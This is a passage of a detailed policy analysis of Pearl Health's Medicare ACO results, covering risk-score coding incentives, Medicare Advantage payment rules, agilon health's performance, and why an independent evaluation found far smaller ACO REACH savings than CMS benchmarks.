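| Difference from the national trend | 2023 group, first year | 2023 group, second year | 2024 group, first year |
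|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | −8% | −10% | −5% |
| Emergency visits | −6% | −9% | −2% |
| Readmissions | −3% | −12% | −1% |
| Total cost of care | −4% | −6% | −4% |

This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for national changes in the use of care. If the 4% reduction in cost were real, it would save about $560 a year for a patient who would otherwise cost $14,000. All four measures improved in both groups.

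But the practices chose to join Pearl, so they may have already been improving or been more willing to change than the average practice. Nobody assigned practices to Pearl at random, although Pearl calls the national comparison group "randomized". Pearl adjusted the results for recorded diagnoses, so more thorough recording could make spending look lower than expected. The analysis doesn't include the number of patients or the margin of error, and Pearl notes that it isn't peer reviewed.

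Even a real improvement might come from the practices' new financial incentives or Pearl's care managers rather than the software. CMS (2026) reports lower costs across ACO REACH in 2024, but that result combines many companies, so it can't show whether Pearl's platform lowered costs.

Pearl could run a much better test as it introduces its Care Orchestration agents. It could give them to a randomly chosen half of its practices, wait six months to a year before giving them to the rest, and compare the two groups' total spending for all eligible patients, including those the agents never reached. With more than 250,000 patients, Pearl may be able to detect an effect of a few percent.

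## Risk scores, diagnosis coding and the move into Medicare Advantage

An ACO can earn more without preventing any illness, because CMS raises its benchmark when doctors record more of their patients' diagnoses. Medicare Advantage plans also earn more this way, and the limits on them are looser. Pearl already helps practices review their diagnosis records, and entering Medicare Advantage would make that work more valuable.

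### From a diagnosis to a benchmark

When a doctor treats a patient for Crohn's disease, the claim to Medicare carries a diagnosis code. CMS sorts these codes into 115 groups of related conditions and gives each group a weight based on how much the condition usually adds to a patient's costs. A patient's risk score is the sum of the weights for their conditions and a weight for their age and sex. A score of 1.0 means average expected costs.

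CMS's *ACO REACH and Kidney Care Choices Models PY2026 Risk Adjustment* gives the example of a 67-year-old woman with three recorded conditions. The last column shows the dollar value of each weight, assuming a benchmark of $14,000 for an average patient.

| | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 65 to 69 | 0.330 | $4,620 |
| Crohn's disease | 0.550 | $7,700 |
| Severe kidney disease (stage 4) | 0.514 | $7,200 |
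| Moderate kidney disease (stage 3) | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 1.394 | $19,520 |

The stage 3 diagnosis adds nothing to the score because CMS counts only the most serious recorded form of a disease. CMS also raises the score slightly for patients with five or more conditions. In another CMS example, an 88-year-old man with five conditions scores 3.040, about three times the average, and 0.050 of that is for the number of conditions.

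CMS then divides every score by the national average for comparable patients, which keeps the average at 1.0. An ACO therefore gains when its scores rise faster than the national average. If doctors everywhere recorded 2% more illness, no ACO would gain.

The diagnoses come from the previous year, so claims from 2025 set the scores for 2026. If no doctor records a patient's heart failure during 2025, it drops out of her 2026 score, even though she still has it. Patients new to Medicare get a score based on age, sex and a few other personal details until they have a full calendar year of claims.

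If an ACO's average risk score rises from 1.00 to 1.03 on a $14,000 benchmark, the benchmark rises by $420 per patient, or $4.2 million for 10,000 patients, with no change in their care. In the earlier example, the Global ACO whose patients cost $131 million gained $4.1 million under the 2026 rules. The higher score would almost double its gain, to $8.2 million.

For most of the benchmark, a high risk score helps an ACO only if the score has grown. CMS sets this part by dividing the ACO's past spending by its past risk score, which gives the cost of an average patient, and multiplying the result by the current score. If the score had also been 1.03 in the earlier years, past spending of $14,000 would become about $13,590 for an average patient, and the benchmark would again be $14,000. Practices with incomplete records therefore have the most to gain when a company such as Pearl helps them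 code. The regional part of the benchmark, 40% to 45% in 2026, starts from other patients' costs, so a high score raises it even without growth.

### ACO REACH's limits on rising scores

CMS limits score growth in ACO REACH because it expects ACOs to respond to this incentive. It first caps the change in each ACO's score since 2022 at 3% in either direction. The cap also protects an ACO whose recorded illness falls sharply.

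CMS next compares the average score across all ACOs in the program with the average in 2019. If the average has risen, CMS lowers every ACO's score by up to 1% to offset the increase. In the example above, the full 1% reduction would cut the gain from $420 per patient to about $277. One ACO's coding can therefore slightly lower another's benchmark.

For 2026, CMS added a 3% ceiling on risk score growth since 2019. CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* explains that some ACOs' scores had grown a great deal between 2019 and 2022, before the existing cap's starting point. The table shows an ACO whose score rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.04 in 2022 and 1.10 in 2026.

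| | Score | Benchmark per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before any limit | 1.100 | $15,400 |
| After the 3% cap on growth since 2022 | 1.071 | $15,000 |
| After the program-wide reduction of 1% | 1.061 | $14,850 |
| After the new 3% ceiling on growth since 2019 | 1.030 | $14,420 |

The new ceiling costs this ACO about $430 per patient, or $4.3 million for 10,000 patients. Without any limits, its benchmark would be $9.8 million higher.

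CMS also ended an exemption that favored fast-growing companies. Until 2026, an ACO was exempt from the caps if it had at least three times as many patients as in the reference year. Pearl has grown quickly, but it hasn't disclosed whether either of its ACOs used the exemption. Patients who choose their own doctor still don't count toward the caps in their first year, because the ACO wasn't responsible for their earlier diagnoses.

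In its guide for practices, Pearl Health predicted that the 2026 ceiling would have little effect on practices with typical coding. That may be right, but growth within the limits is still worth a lot. A 3% rise in benchmarks across all $3.6 billion of care that Pearl manages would add $108 million a year, before CMS, the practices and Pearl took their shares.

### Accurate codes and fair payment

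Fuller coding may benefit patients. A doctor who reviews an old blood test and records stage 4 kidney disease may also change a harmful prescription or refer the patient to a specialist. Payment that ignores the disease would penalize practices that take on very sick people. CMS accepts that better care management will lead to more complete coding, and that more coding doesn't necessarily involve fraud, since doctors have some discretion over which diagnoses they record.

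But CMS raises the benchmark by the same amount whether or not the doctor treats the kidney disease after recording it. The increase counts as savings even if spending hasn't changed.

Even an accurate code can lead to overpayment. CMS calculated the weights from the costs of patients in Traditional Medicare, where doctors often leave out diagnoses that don't affect their fees. Suppose 150 patients have diabetes, but doctors record it only for the sickest 100, who cost an average of $2,000 more than other patients. CMS then sets the weight at $2,000. An organization that records all 150 also receives $2,000 for each of the 50 milder cases, although they cost much less.

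A practice could show which effect is larger by reporting how often a newly recorded diagnosis led to a new treatment, test or referral. In its guide, Pearl described a "retrospective chart accuracy review program", in which reviewers check past records. It also promised tools for "prospective coding", which normally means suggesting diagnoses before or during a visit. Pearl hasn't published how many codes its reviews add, how many they remove or what care follows.

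### What Medicare pays private plans

In Medicare Advantage, a member's risk score directly affects the plan's income. For each member, CMS pays the plan a monthly base amount, which depends on the plan's bid and local costs, multiplied by the member's risk score. It also pays rebates, which plans use mainly for extra benefits such as dental care and lower charges. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that payments will average $16,242 per member in 2026, including $2,660 in rebates.

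CMS reduces every plan's scores by 5.9% to offset heavier coding. Under the 2027 rules, CMS divides the score of 1.394 for the 67-year-old woman in its example by a national factor of 1.079, then reduces the result by 5.9%, leaving about 1.216. With a base amount of $14,000, her plan would receive about $17,000 a year. The stage 4 kidney diagnosis alone accounts for about $6,300 of that.

Medicare Advantage doesn't cap each organization's risk-score growth, as ACO REACH does at 3%. It instead cuts every plan's scores by 5.9%, which penalizes plans that code conservatively and lets aggressive coders keep most of their gain. A plan that codes like Traditional Medicare loses 5.9%, while one whose scores are 20% higher for similar patients still ends up about 13% ahead. MedPAC found eight organizations with coding at least that intensive in 2024. It also found that 16% of members were in plans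 whose extra coding didn't offset the cut.

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay $76 billion (14%) more for Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would if they were in Traditional Medicare. Heavier coding accounts for $22 billion of this, or roughly $600 per member. Another $57 billion comes from favorable selection, in which plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. Without those two effects, plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than Traditional Medicare. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* projects the combined overpayment from MedPAC's figures.

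The estimate was 20% in 2025 and fell mainly because CMS finished phasing in its current risk model, Version 28 (V28). V28 changed how CMS groups and pays for the conditions whose coding varies most between doctors. MedPAC projects that members' scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in Traditional Medicare, down from 14% in 2024. Both figures are before the 5.9% cut, which narrows the 2026 gap to about 4%. MedPAC calculates that each year of the phase-in, from 2024 to 2026, reduced the gap by 2.9 percentage points.

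Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is the difference after the 5.9% cut, it is at most half of MedPAC's figure, but on projected payments of $615 billion it would still be $9 billion to $12 billion a year. If it is the difference before the cut, CMS already takes back more than plans gain from coding. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes the criticism as part of an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings. The CMS leaders' estimate deserves more weight than an insurer's would, since their agency pays the plans. The estimate makes the size of the coding overpayment uncertain, but it doesn't address the larger sum that MedPAC attributes to selection.

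### The 2026 and 2027 payment rules

CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2025) projected that payments to plans would rise 5.06%, or more than $25 billion, in 2026, even as the V28 risk-adjustment model took full effect.

The increase for 2027 is smaller. CMS proposed 0.09% in January 2026 and settled on 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, in April. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS expects heavier coding and similar trends to raise scores by another 2.50%, for a total increase of 4.98%. A plan whose scores stayed level would get about half that increase.

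CMS had also proposed a new risk model using diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024. It dropped the proposal so that plans would have more time to adjust to V28, and will keep using weights based on 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs. CMS also kept the coding cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* (Becker's, 2026).

The most important change for coding companies concerns chart reviews, in which a plan searches a member's old records for diagnoses missing from the claims and sends them to CMS. Until now, these diagnoses could count even if the plan didn't link them to a particular visit or service. From 2027, CMS will ignore unlinked diagnoses, except for members who have switched insurers. It will also ignore diagnoses from audio-only appointments. CMS expects the chart review rule to lower payments by 1.53% on average.

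Traditional Medicare was already stricter about this, because ACO REACH takes its diagnoses from claims. An unrecorded disease that Pearl's reviewers find in an old chart can affect the benchmark only once it appears on a valid claim, usually after the doctor deals with it at a visit. The new rule moves Medicare Advantage closer to that approach, which could help companies that work with doctors during appointments.

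### Audits and AI chart review

CMS checks plans' diagnoses by requesting the medical records behind a sample of them. If a record doesn't support a code, the plan owes CMS money. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, up from about 60, and planned to increase its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000.

The amount a plan must repay depends on whether CMS can apply the error rate in a sample to the whole contract. Suppose auditors check 200 diagnoses worth $2,000 each and reject 20. Repaying only those would cost the plan $40,000. If the plan had submitted 50,000 similar diagnoses and CMS applied the same 10% error rate to all of them, the plan would owe $10 million. In September 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down, on procedural grounds, the 2023 CMS rule that allowed this.

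The Justice Department can also sue over false diagnoses. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage overpayments raise costs for all seniors* reports that Kaiser and CVS agreed to pay to settle allegations, without admitting wrongdoing. Medical groups that share a plan's income may also share its repayments. Agilon health (2026), a listed company based in Ohio that does similar work to Pearl's, disclosed "repayment obligations arising out of payor audits" to investors as a risk.

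AI makes it cheaper to look for missing codes. Diabetes with complications has a weight of 0.166, which would be worth about $2,000 a year to a plan with a $14,000 base amount. A review that found one such code in every 100 charts would pay for itself at up to $20 per chart. Human coders would struggle to read a long record for that price, but software can read every chart after every visit.

The same software can remove unsupported codes. *Charta Health Raises $55M to Establish Pre-Claim Ground Truth* (Pennic, 2026) describes a company whose AI reads a doctor's note as soon as it is final, suggests codes that the note supports and deletes those that might fail an audit. In November, Charta launched separate versions for providers and insurers that run on the same core system. Charta argues that this will settle disagreements before anyone submits a claim.

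A shared system could reduce honest mistakes, but it wouldn't remove the financial incentive. Providers and plans in the same risk contract both gain from a higher score, and Medicare, which pays for it, isn't a customer of either version. Software that finds every supportable code would also lead to overpayment from accurate codes, as in the diabetes example. Auditors could use AI to reject false codes more quickly, but they would have no grounds to reject true ones. CMS would have to recalculate the weights or increase the 5.9% cut to correct that overpayment.

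### How Pearl would earn money from the plans

Pearl hasn't published terms for any Medicare Advantage contract. Plans usually pay companies like it in one of three ways. A plan can pay a monthly fee for coordinating care, share any savings when spending falls below a target, or hand over a fixed percentage of its Medicare payment and leave the company responsible for most medical costs.

Suppose a plan under the percentage arrangement receives $14,000 per member and passes on 85%, or $11,900. If care costs 88.5% of that amount, about $1,370 per member is left to pay the practices and the company. If care costs 104%, they lose $476 per member before paying for any staff or software. For 10,000 members, the surplus in the first case would be about $13.7 million, and the loss in the second about $4.8 million.

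A 3% rise in risk scores would add $357 per member, or about $3.6 million for 10,000 members. The company would therefore have a strong reason to improve coding, even if the plan did most of that work.

In Traditional Medicare, Pearl gets claims from CMS and works with one set of program rules for all the patients in an ACO. In Medicare Advantage, it would need data from each insurer and a separate agreement with each. Plans have their own benefits, doctor networks and approval requirements, so a suggested referral that suits one patient could be outside another's network.

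These differences explain why Kopko said the plans need closer claims links and stronger risk adjustment support. He also told Fierce Healthcare that Pearl must add tools that fit each plan's structure and can be used during appointments, and he described this as extending a system that already works. Scheduling and follow-up after hospital stays should transfer easily. Estimating profit and loss will be harder because it depends on each contract and on how quickly the insurer sends its data.

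Pearl doesn't appear to have announced a Medicare Advantage contract since July. At the start of 2026, it referred to "Medicare Advantage–ready strategies", which doesn't necessarily mean it had such a contract. Its November posts discussed the Shared Savings Program and LEAD. According to Pearl's review of 2025, some of the medical groups that joined its network that year already have their own Medicare Advantage contracts, which could help Pearl enter that market.

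### Agilon health's experience in both markets

Agilon shows how differently the same kind of company can perform in the two parts of Medicare. It takes on financial risk with independent doctors, mainly in Medicare Advantage, and also runs ACOs in Traditional Medicare.

By agilon's account, its eight ACOs produced $229 million in gross savings in 2024, or 13.6% of their benchmarks, for about 121,000 patients. Medicare received $54 million of that. The benchmark works out to about $13,900 per patient, close to Pearl's average spending. The ACOs added $33 million to agilon's adjusted earnings, which exclude interest, taxes, depreciation and some other costs. The company as a whole still lost $154 million on the same measure, according to the 2025 annual results from agilon health (2026).

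The table separates the ACOs' contribution from the rest of the business. The 2025 ACO figure is the forecast agilon health (2025) gave that November, and the 2026 column uses the company's latest forecasts.

| Adjusted earnings | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACOs | +$33 million | +$40–45 million | +$40–45 million |
| Everything else | −$187 million | About −$340 million | +$105–110 million |
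| Whole company | −$154 million | −$296 million | +$150 million |

"Everything else" includes head office costs as well as Medicare Advantage, so it overstates the losses on patients' care. In 2024, agilon's income from plans exceeded its members' medical costs by $205 million, but payments to doctors and running costs came to more than that. In 2025, medical costs alone exceeded income from plans by $57 million.

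That was a change of about $500 per member, or a little over 4% of revenue. Several pressures could produce a change that small. Medical costs were rising quickly, V28 was reducing payments for many of the same diagnoses, and some of agilon's contracts with insurers were unprofitable. Agilon also lacked the timely information it needed to respond to rising costs and set aside enough money for them. In August 2025, when its chief executive stepped down, agilon health (2025) withdrew its earnings forecast for the year and said it was still working to improve the "visibility" of its financial and clinical data.

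The business recovered in 2026. In the second quarter, agilon health (2026) reported adjusted earnings of $70 million, compared with a loss of $83 million a year before. *Agilon Health Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) reports third-quarter adjusted earnings of $64 million, compared with a loss of $91 million. Medical costs fell from 104% of the related revenue to 88.5%, and agilon raised its forecast for the year from $85 million to $150 million.

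Better care may explain part of the improvement, and agilon credits its programs for heart failure and other conditions. But the company also benefited from higher Medicare rates, renegotiated contracts covering about 80% of its members, and its exit from unprofitable markets. Membership fell from 503,000 to 454,000 in a year, and about 39,000 of the remaining members are covered by care coordination fees.

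Risk scores also raised agilon's earnings. Third-quarter earnings beat the middle of its forecast by about $64 million, of which $23 million came from a higher estimate of risk adjustment income, $12 million from lower medical costs in the first half of the year, and $11 million from the ACOs. VectorShift (2026), summarizing the second-quarter results, put the year's benefit from risk adjustment at about 3% and reported that agilon didn't expect the same level in 2027. Three percent of the forecast revenue of $5.88 billion would be about $176 million, more than the company's adjusted earnings for the year. Agilon attributes the extra revenue to better diagnosis, assessment and treatment, but its results don't separate the value of new treatment from that of new codes.

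Pearl might avoid losses like agilon's in Medicare Advantage. It could begin with fees or a limited share of savings, and wait until it has a year or two of an insurer's claims before accepting full responsibility for costs. But agilon had successful ACOs throughout its worst years, so Pearl's record in Traditional Medicare is weak evidence of how it would do with private plans. Agilon now expects its ACO membership to grow from about 110,000 to 160,000 in 2027, mostly through the Shared Savings Program, so it is expanding in Traditional Medicare while Pearl prepares to enter Medicare Advantage.

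## Whether the savings are real

Pearl projects $500 million in gross savings, the amount by which its patients' care costs less than the benchmarks before anyone takes a share. Savings of that size look ordinary next to the results CMS published for ACO REACH in 2024. But an independent evaluation found less than a third of the gross savings that CMS reported for that year, and found that Medicare spent slightly more than it would have without the program.

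### The $500 million projection

In its July 2026 announcement, Pearl Health forecast $500 million in gross savings and, in the same sentence, three times as many patients by the end of 2026 as in 2024. It is unclear whether those dates also apply to the savings.

If they do, the savings come from three years in which Pearl managed about $1.6 billion, $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion of spending, $7.6 billion in total. The projected savings are 6.6% of that total, close to the 6.7% average for ACO REACH in 2024. But CMS divides savings by the benchmark, which is larger than spending when an ACO saves money. Calculated that way, Pearl's figure is about 6.2%, or 6.8% using the lower spending totals Kopko gave Chowdhry. On this reading, Pearl expects to do about as well as the average ACO in the program.

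If the $500 million were all saved in 2026, it would be about 12% of the benchmark, almost twice the average. If the total also includes 2023, the rate is below 6.2%.

The number is also mostly a forecast. When Pearl announced it on July 8, CMS had published ACO REACH results only through 2023. The 2024 results came out the next day, but there were still none for 2025 and 2026, which account for almost four-fifths of the $7.6 billion. The 2026 spending figure is annualized. Pearl hasn't published the benchmarks behind the projection or listed the programs it covers, and it warns in the announcement that its financial projections are "inherently uncertain and speculative in nature".

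### What Pearl's own ACOs earned

CMS publishes results for every ACO in the program. *ACO REACH Financial and Quality Results* (2025) is a data file that covers 2021 to 2023 and includes savings rates and quality results. A separate spreadsheet covers 2024. Neither file was accessible, so the results below are the ones the program requires Pearl to post. They don't include patient numbers or gross savings rates.

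Pearl Health's *About Pearl Primary Care Network* covers the ACO that now uses the Professional option, and its *About The Pearl Network* covers the one that uses the Global option. The 2023 averages come from CMS's *ACO REACH Model* (2024), and the 2024 averages come from CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Performance Results Highlights* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
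|---|---|---|
| Pearl Primary Care Network, net result | −$14.3 million | +$3.0 million |
| Pearl Primary Care Network, quality score | 67.1% | 92.9% |
| Pearl Network, net result | −$5.5 million | Not yet reported |
| Share of all ACOs in the program that gained | 73% | 83% |
| Average quality score, excluding High Needs ACOs | 78.6% | 80.4% |

Pearl's two ACOs lost a combined $19.8 million in 2023, their first year. Inexperience explains only part of the loss, because the ACOs that joined that year gained an average of 1.7%. The loss equals more than a third of the $55 million in equity that Pearl raised in January 2023, although its practices may have covered some of the loss.

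In 2024, Pearl Primary Care Network moved from a loss to a small gain of $3.0 million. If it was already using the Professional option, under which an ACO keeps at most half of its savings, that gain implies total savings of about $6 million. Pearl's projection, spread evenly over its managed spending, would require about $105 million in savings in 2024. Nearly $100 million would have to come from Pearl Network, from business outside ACO REACH, or from higher savings rates in 2025 and 2026. If Pearl saved only $20 million in 2024, for example, it would need to save 8% of its managed spending over the next two years to meet the projection.

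The ACO's quality score rose by almost 26 points, but the underlying measures changed much less. Readmissions fell from 15.87% to 15.41%, and the share of patients who received timely follow-up rose from 73.15% to 77.33%. Unplanned admissions among patients with several chronic conditions rose slightly, and the patient survey score fell from 93.44% to 91.56%. CMS also awards points for improvement and for reporting data about patients, so a score can rise much faster than the measures do.

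Pearl gives each client that is large enough its own risk pool, so one group's results don't affect another's. An ACO's total can therefore hide both successful and unsuccessful practices. Suppose one group saves $2 million and another overspends by $5 million. Ignoring the discount, CMS would bill a Global ACO $3 million. If Pearl pays the first group its $2 million, it must collect the full $5 million from the second or cover the shortfall itself.

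Pearl reports that practices and affiliated providers received all of Pearl Primary Care Network's shared savings for 2024. It doesn't explain how it earned income from this ACO. That income could come from separate payments by the practices.

The 2023 losses appear to conflict with Pearl's analysis of the same year, which found that patients at the practices that started in 2023 cost 4% less than the national trend. But a practice can beat the national trend and still miss its benchmark. The two results may also cover different patients. CMS's 2023 participant list names Pearl as the parent organization of a third ACO, run by Allina Health System in Minnesota, and Pearl's pages for its own two ACOs don't include the Allina ACO's result. Still, neither of Pearl's own ACOs earned shared savings that year.

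Pearl also has ACOs in the Shared Savings Program, which may account for some of its growth outside ACO REACH. Pearl lists 2025 as the first year for Pearl Care 1 and Pearl Care 4, and says another ACO began in 2026. It has posted no financial results for any of these ACOs.

### ACO REACH's results for 2024

On July 9, 2026, CMS reported that ACO REACH had saved $2.511 billion before sharing in 2024, or 6.7% of its benchmarks. ACOs received $1.522 billion of that, and CMS kept $988.3 million, up from $694.6 million in 2023. Of the 115 ACOs, 96 gained and 19 lost. Gross savings were $88.04 per patient per month, 24% more than the year before.

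About 95% of the CMS share, or roughly $940 million, came from the 3% discount that CMS takes from Global ACOs' benchmarks. Only about $50 million came from sharing gains and losses with ACOs. The discount reduces what CMS would otherwise pay out, but whether it leaves Medicare better off depends on how accurate the benchmarks are. If a benchmark is 3% higher than what the patients would have cost anyway, the discount only cancels the error.

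ACOs' results varied widely around these averages. Healthcare Dive reported that Physicians Healthcare Collaborative, in North Carolina, earned $183.2 million, or 12% of everything ACOs received. An ACO owned by CVS lost $69.5 million. Vytalize Health, which helps practices take on financial risk much as Pearl does, lost the most, $99.7 million, although this was only 4.2% of its benchmark. The ACOs run by agilon health, another company in the same business, had gross savings of $229 million. So a company like Pearl could do very well or very badly in a year when the program as a whole did well.

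The total also leaves out some ACOs that might have done badly. Seven of the 122 ACOs that began 2024 in the program left before a March 31 deadline, so they weren't responsible for any losses that year. An ACO that expected to lose money had good reason to leave by then.

### Why an independent evaluation found less

CMS pays NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to evaluate the program. *Evaluation of the ACO REACH Model* (Lowell, 2026) reports the results through 2023. CMS released early results for 2024 at the same time.

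| | Against benchmarks | Against comparison patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gross spending, 2024 | $2.511 billion lower (6.7%) | $706.1 million lower (2.2%) |
| Medicare's net spending, 2024 | $988.3 million lower | $55.3 million higher (0.2%) |
| Medicare's net spending, 2021–2024 | About $2.1 billion lower | $492.5 million higher (0.6%) |

The evaluation uses a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in costs over time for ACO REACH patients with the change for similar patients in the same areas whose doctors are mostly outside the program.

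Suppose an ACO's patients cost $12,000 each before the program and $14,000 in 2024. Over the same period, the cost of comparison patients rose by $2,300, from $12,200 to $14,500. If the ACO's patients had followed the same trend, they would have cost $14,300, so the ACO lowered spending by $300 per patient.

CMS instead uses a benchmark to settle with the ACO. If the benchmark is $15,000, the same patients produce gross savings of $1,000. The next table shows where the money goes if the ACO receives $600 of those savings.

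| Per patient | CMS settlement | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $15,000 | $14,300 |
| Actual cost | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Gross savings | $1,000 | $300 |
| Payment to the ACO | $600 | $600 |
| Payment that another ACO would have received | Not counted | $280 |
| Medicare's net result | Saves $400 | Spends $20 more |

The fifth row is there because some of these patients would otherwise have been in the Shared Savings Program, where Medicare would also have paid bonuses. The evaluation subtracts such payments. ACO REACH paid ACOs about $640 per patient in 2024, but the evaluation's net result is $333 per patient worse than its gross result. The subtracted payments to other ACOs probably explain most of the difference between $640 and $333, although the evaluation covers a slightly different set of patients.

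The main disagreement is over the first row. A benchmark can exceed what patients would otherwise have cost. Regional rates can inflate it for ACOs with low-cost patients, and fuller diagnosis coding also raises it. Because the program is voluntary, it attracts organizations that expect favorable benchmarks. Lowell lists selective entry in 2023 and the departure of ACOs that had done badly among the likely reasons the evaluation's own results improved that year.

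The gap can be large for High Needs ACOs, which care for very sick patients. They saved an average of 17.7% against their benchmarks in 2024, according to NAACOS's *ACO REACH Model Financial and Quality Results for Performance Year 2024* (2026), but 8.9% against comparison patients. In the program's early years, CMS based their benchmarks entirely on regional rates. These ACOs reduced the cost of care by $3,560 per patient, but after incentive payments Medicare spent $3,643 more per patient than it otherwise would have.

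CMS pays according to the benchmark results, so they are the right ones for predicting Pearl's income. The evaluation is much better evidence of whether ACOs lower the cost of care. CMS says the evaluation's estimates are typically more conservative and account for what would have happened without the program.

CMS's *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* (2026), a statement issued the day after the evaluation results, highlights the fall in gross spending and a net saving among two of the three types of ACO. It doesn't mention that net spending rose across the whole program.

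### Standard and New Entrant ACOs

Both of Pearl's ACOs are Standard ACOs, the type for organizations with experience in Traditional Medicare. Standard ACOs and New Entrant ACOs, which have less experience, together lowered gross spending by 2.0% in 2024, or $275 per patient and $622.9 million in total. After payments to ACOs, Medicare's spending on their patients was 0.1% lower, a saving of $29.7 million. That saving is too small to distinguish from zero, even at the evaluation's 10% significance level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

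The program's net cost in 2024 therefore came from the High Needs ACOs. They had about 1% of the patients in the evaluation but added $85.1 million to Medicare's spending, which outweighed the $29.7 million. For ACOs like Pearl's, the best summary is that Medicare roughly broke even. Lower spending on care paid for the bonuses, with little or nothing left over.

The 2024 results were better than those for 2023, when Standard ACOs lowered gross spending by 0.9%, less than half as much, and raised net spending by $107 million. The ACOs with the most room to cut costs did best. Those that had ever been New Entrants lowered gross spending by 3.5% in 2024, compared with 1.9% for those that had always been Standard.

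Savings also varied by type of organization. Lowell found that Standard ACOs made up of individual practices lowered gross spending by 1.3% in 2023 and by 0.8% over the first three years, while those built around hospital systems raised it by 0.8% over the same three years. Hospital systems lose revenue when their patients avoid the hospital, which may explain part of the difference. Pearl started with independent practices, but some of its recent growth has come from health systems, where the program's record is weaker.

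### Measured improvements in care

Patients in Standard and New Entrant ACOs used less hospital care in 2024 than the comparison group's trend predicted.

| Type of care | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Emergency visits and observation stays | −1.6% |
| Hospital admissions | −2.5% |
| Days in hospital | −3.1% |
| Days in skilled nursing facilities | −3.8% |
| Home health episodes | −3.4% |
| Recommended diabetes care | +2.9% |

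If 1,000 patients would normally have 250 hospital stays in a year, a 2.5% reduction prevents about six. That is modest for any one practice but large across more than two million patients. High Needs ACOs reduced admissions much more, by 13.2%.

These improvements don't depend on the benchmark, and some had no direct effect on ACOs' pay. Diabetes care, for example, wasn't one of the measures that determined their quality payments, and better testing raises spending in the short term. ACOs also reduced hospital stays for conditions that good primary care can often control, such as diabetes and heart failure. This makes it less likely that they improved only the numbers CMS paid them for.

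Fewer home health episodes and nursing facility days are harder to interpret. A patient who goes home from a facility after three weeks instead of four may be better off, or may have left too early. The evaluators treat both as measures of how much care patients used, because the data can't show whether a particular stay was appropriate. Patients in Standard and New Entrant ACOs spent 0.3% more days at home, or about one more day a year, and follow-up after flare-ups of chronic illness improved. Neither result suggests that ACOs saved money by neglecting patients.

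Pearl's own comparison with the national trend showed larger reductions in admissions and total costs than these. Its practices may have done better than average. But the evaluation compared patients with others in the same local markets, while Pearl's national comparison can't account for local changes such as a hospital closing or a clinic opening.

### The dispute over comparison patients

ACO supporters object that many of the comparison patients were in ACOs themselves. In Healthcare Innovation's *In Performance Year 2024, REACH ACOs Generated $2.5 Billion in Savings*, Mara McDermott, chief executive of the advocacy group Accountable for Health, argues that the evaluation method dates from a time when ACOs were rare. More than half of patients in Traditional Medicare now see providers who take part in one. If a REACH ACO and a nearby Shared Savings Program ACO both call patients after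 they leave hospital, both groups improve, and the evaluation counts only the difference between them as ACO REACH's effect.

CMS accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that the comparison may make savings hard to show, and it found more favorable spending results for 2023 when the comparison group included only patients outside accountable care. But it considers this narrower comparison less rigorous. The patients still outside ACOs are a shrinking group, and they increasingly differ from those inside.

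Comparing ACO REACH patients with patients outside any ACO would estimate the overall effect of accountable care, while including patients from other ACOs in the comparison group estimates what ACO REACH adds to the programs Medicare already has. The second comparison is the better test of whether Medicare should pay for ACO REACH, because many of its practices could have joined the Shared Savings Program instead. The first would come closer to testing Pearl's claim that its approach lowers costs compared with ordinary fee-for-service medicine.

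Removing the ACO patients would probably increase gross savings, but it wouldn't necessarily improve Medicare's net result. In the example above, suppose similar patients outside any ACO would have cost $14,500 instead of $14,300. Gross savings would rise from $300 to $500, but the $280 credit would disappear because Medicare wouldn't have paid another ACO for those patients. After the $600 payment, Medicare would spend $100 more per patient instead of $20 more. CMS hasn't specified whether its more favorable results for 2023 were gross or net.

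ACO supporters also point out that the evaluation measures change since a baseline period, so it doesn't count savings ACOs achieved earlier. CMS notes that many Standard ACOs had already spent years in similar programs by then. This is a fair reason not to treat 2.0% as the full effect of accountable care, but it doesn't change how much ACO REACH itself added.

The choice of comparison patients can also change the results substantially. The evaluators first estimated that High Needs ACOs lowered gross spending by 3.5% in 2022, then raised the estimate to 7.3% after revising the comparison group twice. High Needs ACOs are especially difficult to evaluate because they have few patients, many of whom die during the study. Standard ACOs have far more patients, but the results for the early years still differ between reports. CMS once reported that the evaluation found a loss of $632.2 million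 for 2022 alone, while the benchmarks showed $855.6 million in savings. The latest figures imply a net cost of about $245 million for 2021 and 2022 together.

McDermott also objected that the evaluation covers 2023, before several changes to the program. Early results for 2024 partly address this objection, with larger gross savings and a much smaller net cost. CMS expects the stricter rules of 2025 and 2026 to reduce its payments to ACOs, which could turn the small net cost into a saving. Medicare would gain partly by paying companies such as Pearl less for the same reduction in spending.

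### How far the averages apply to Pearl

The evaluation doesn't give results for individual companies, but it suggests a typical effect. If Pearl's practices matched the 2.0% reduction of Standard and New Entrant ACOs over all three years, their $7.6 billion of care would otherwise have cost about $155 million more, which is less than a third of the $500 million projection. Pearl could meet its projection, and be paid accordingly, while lowering the actual cost of care by much less.

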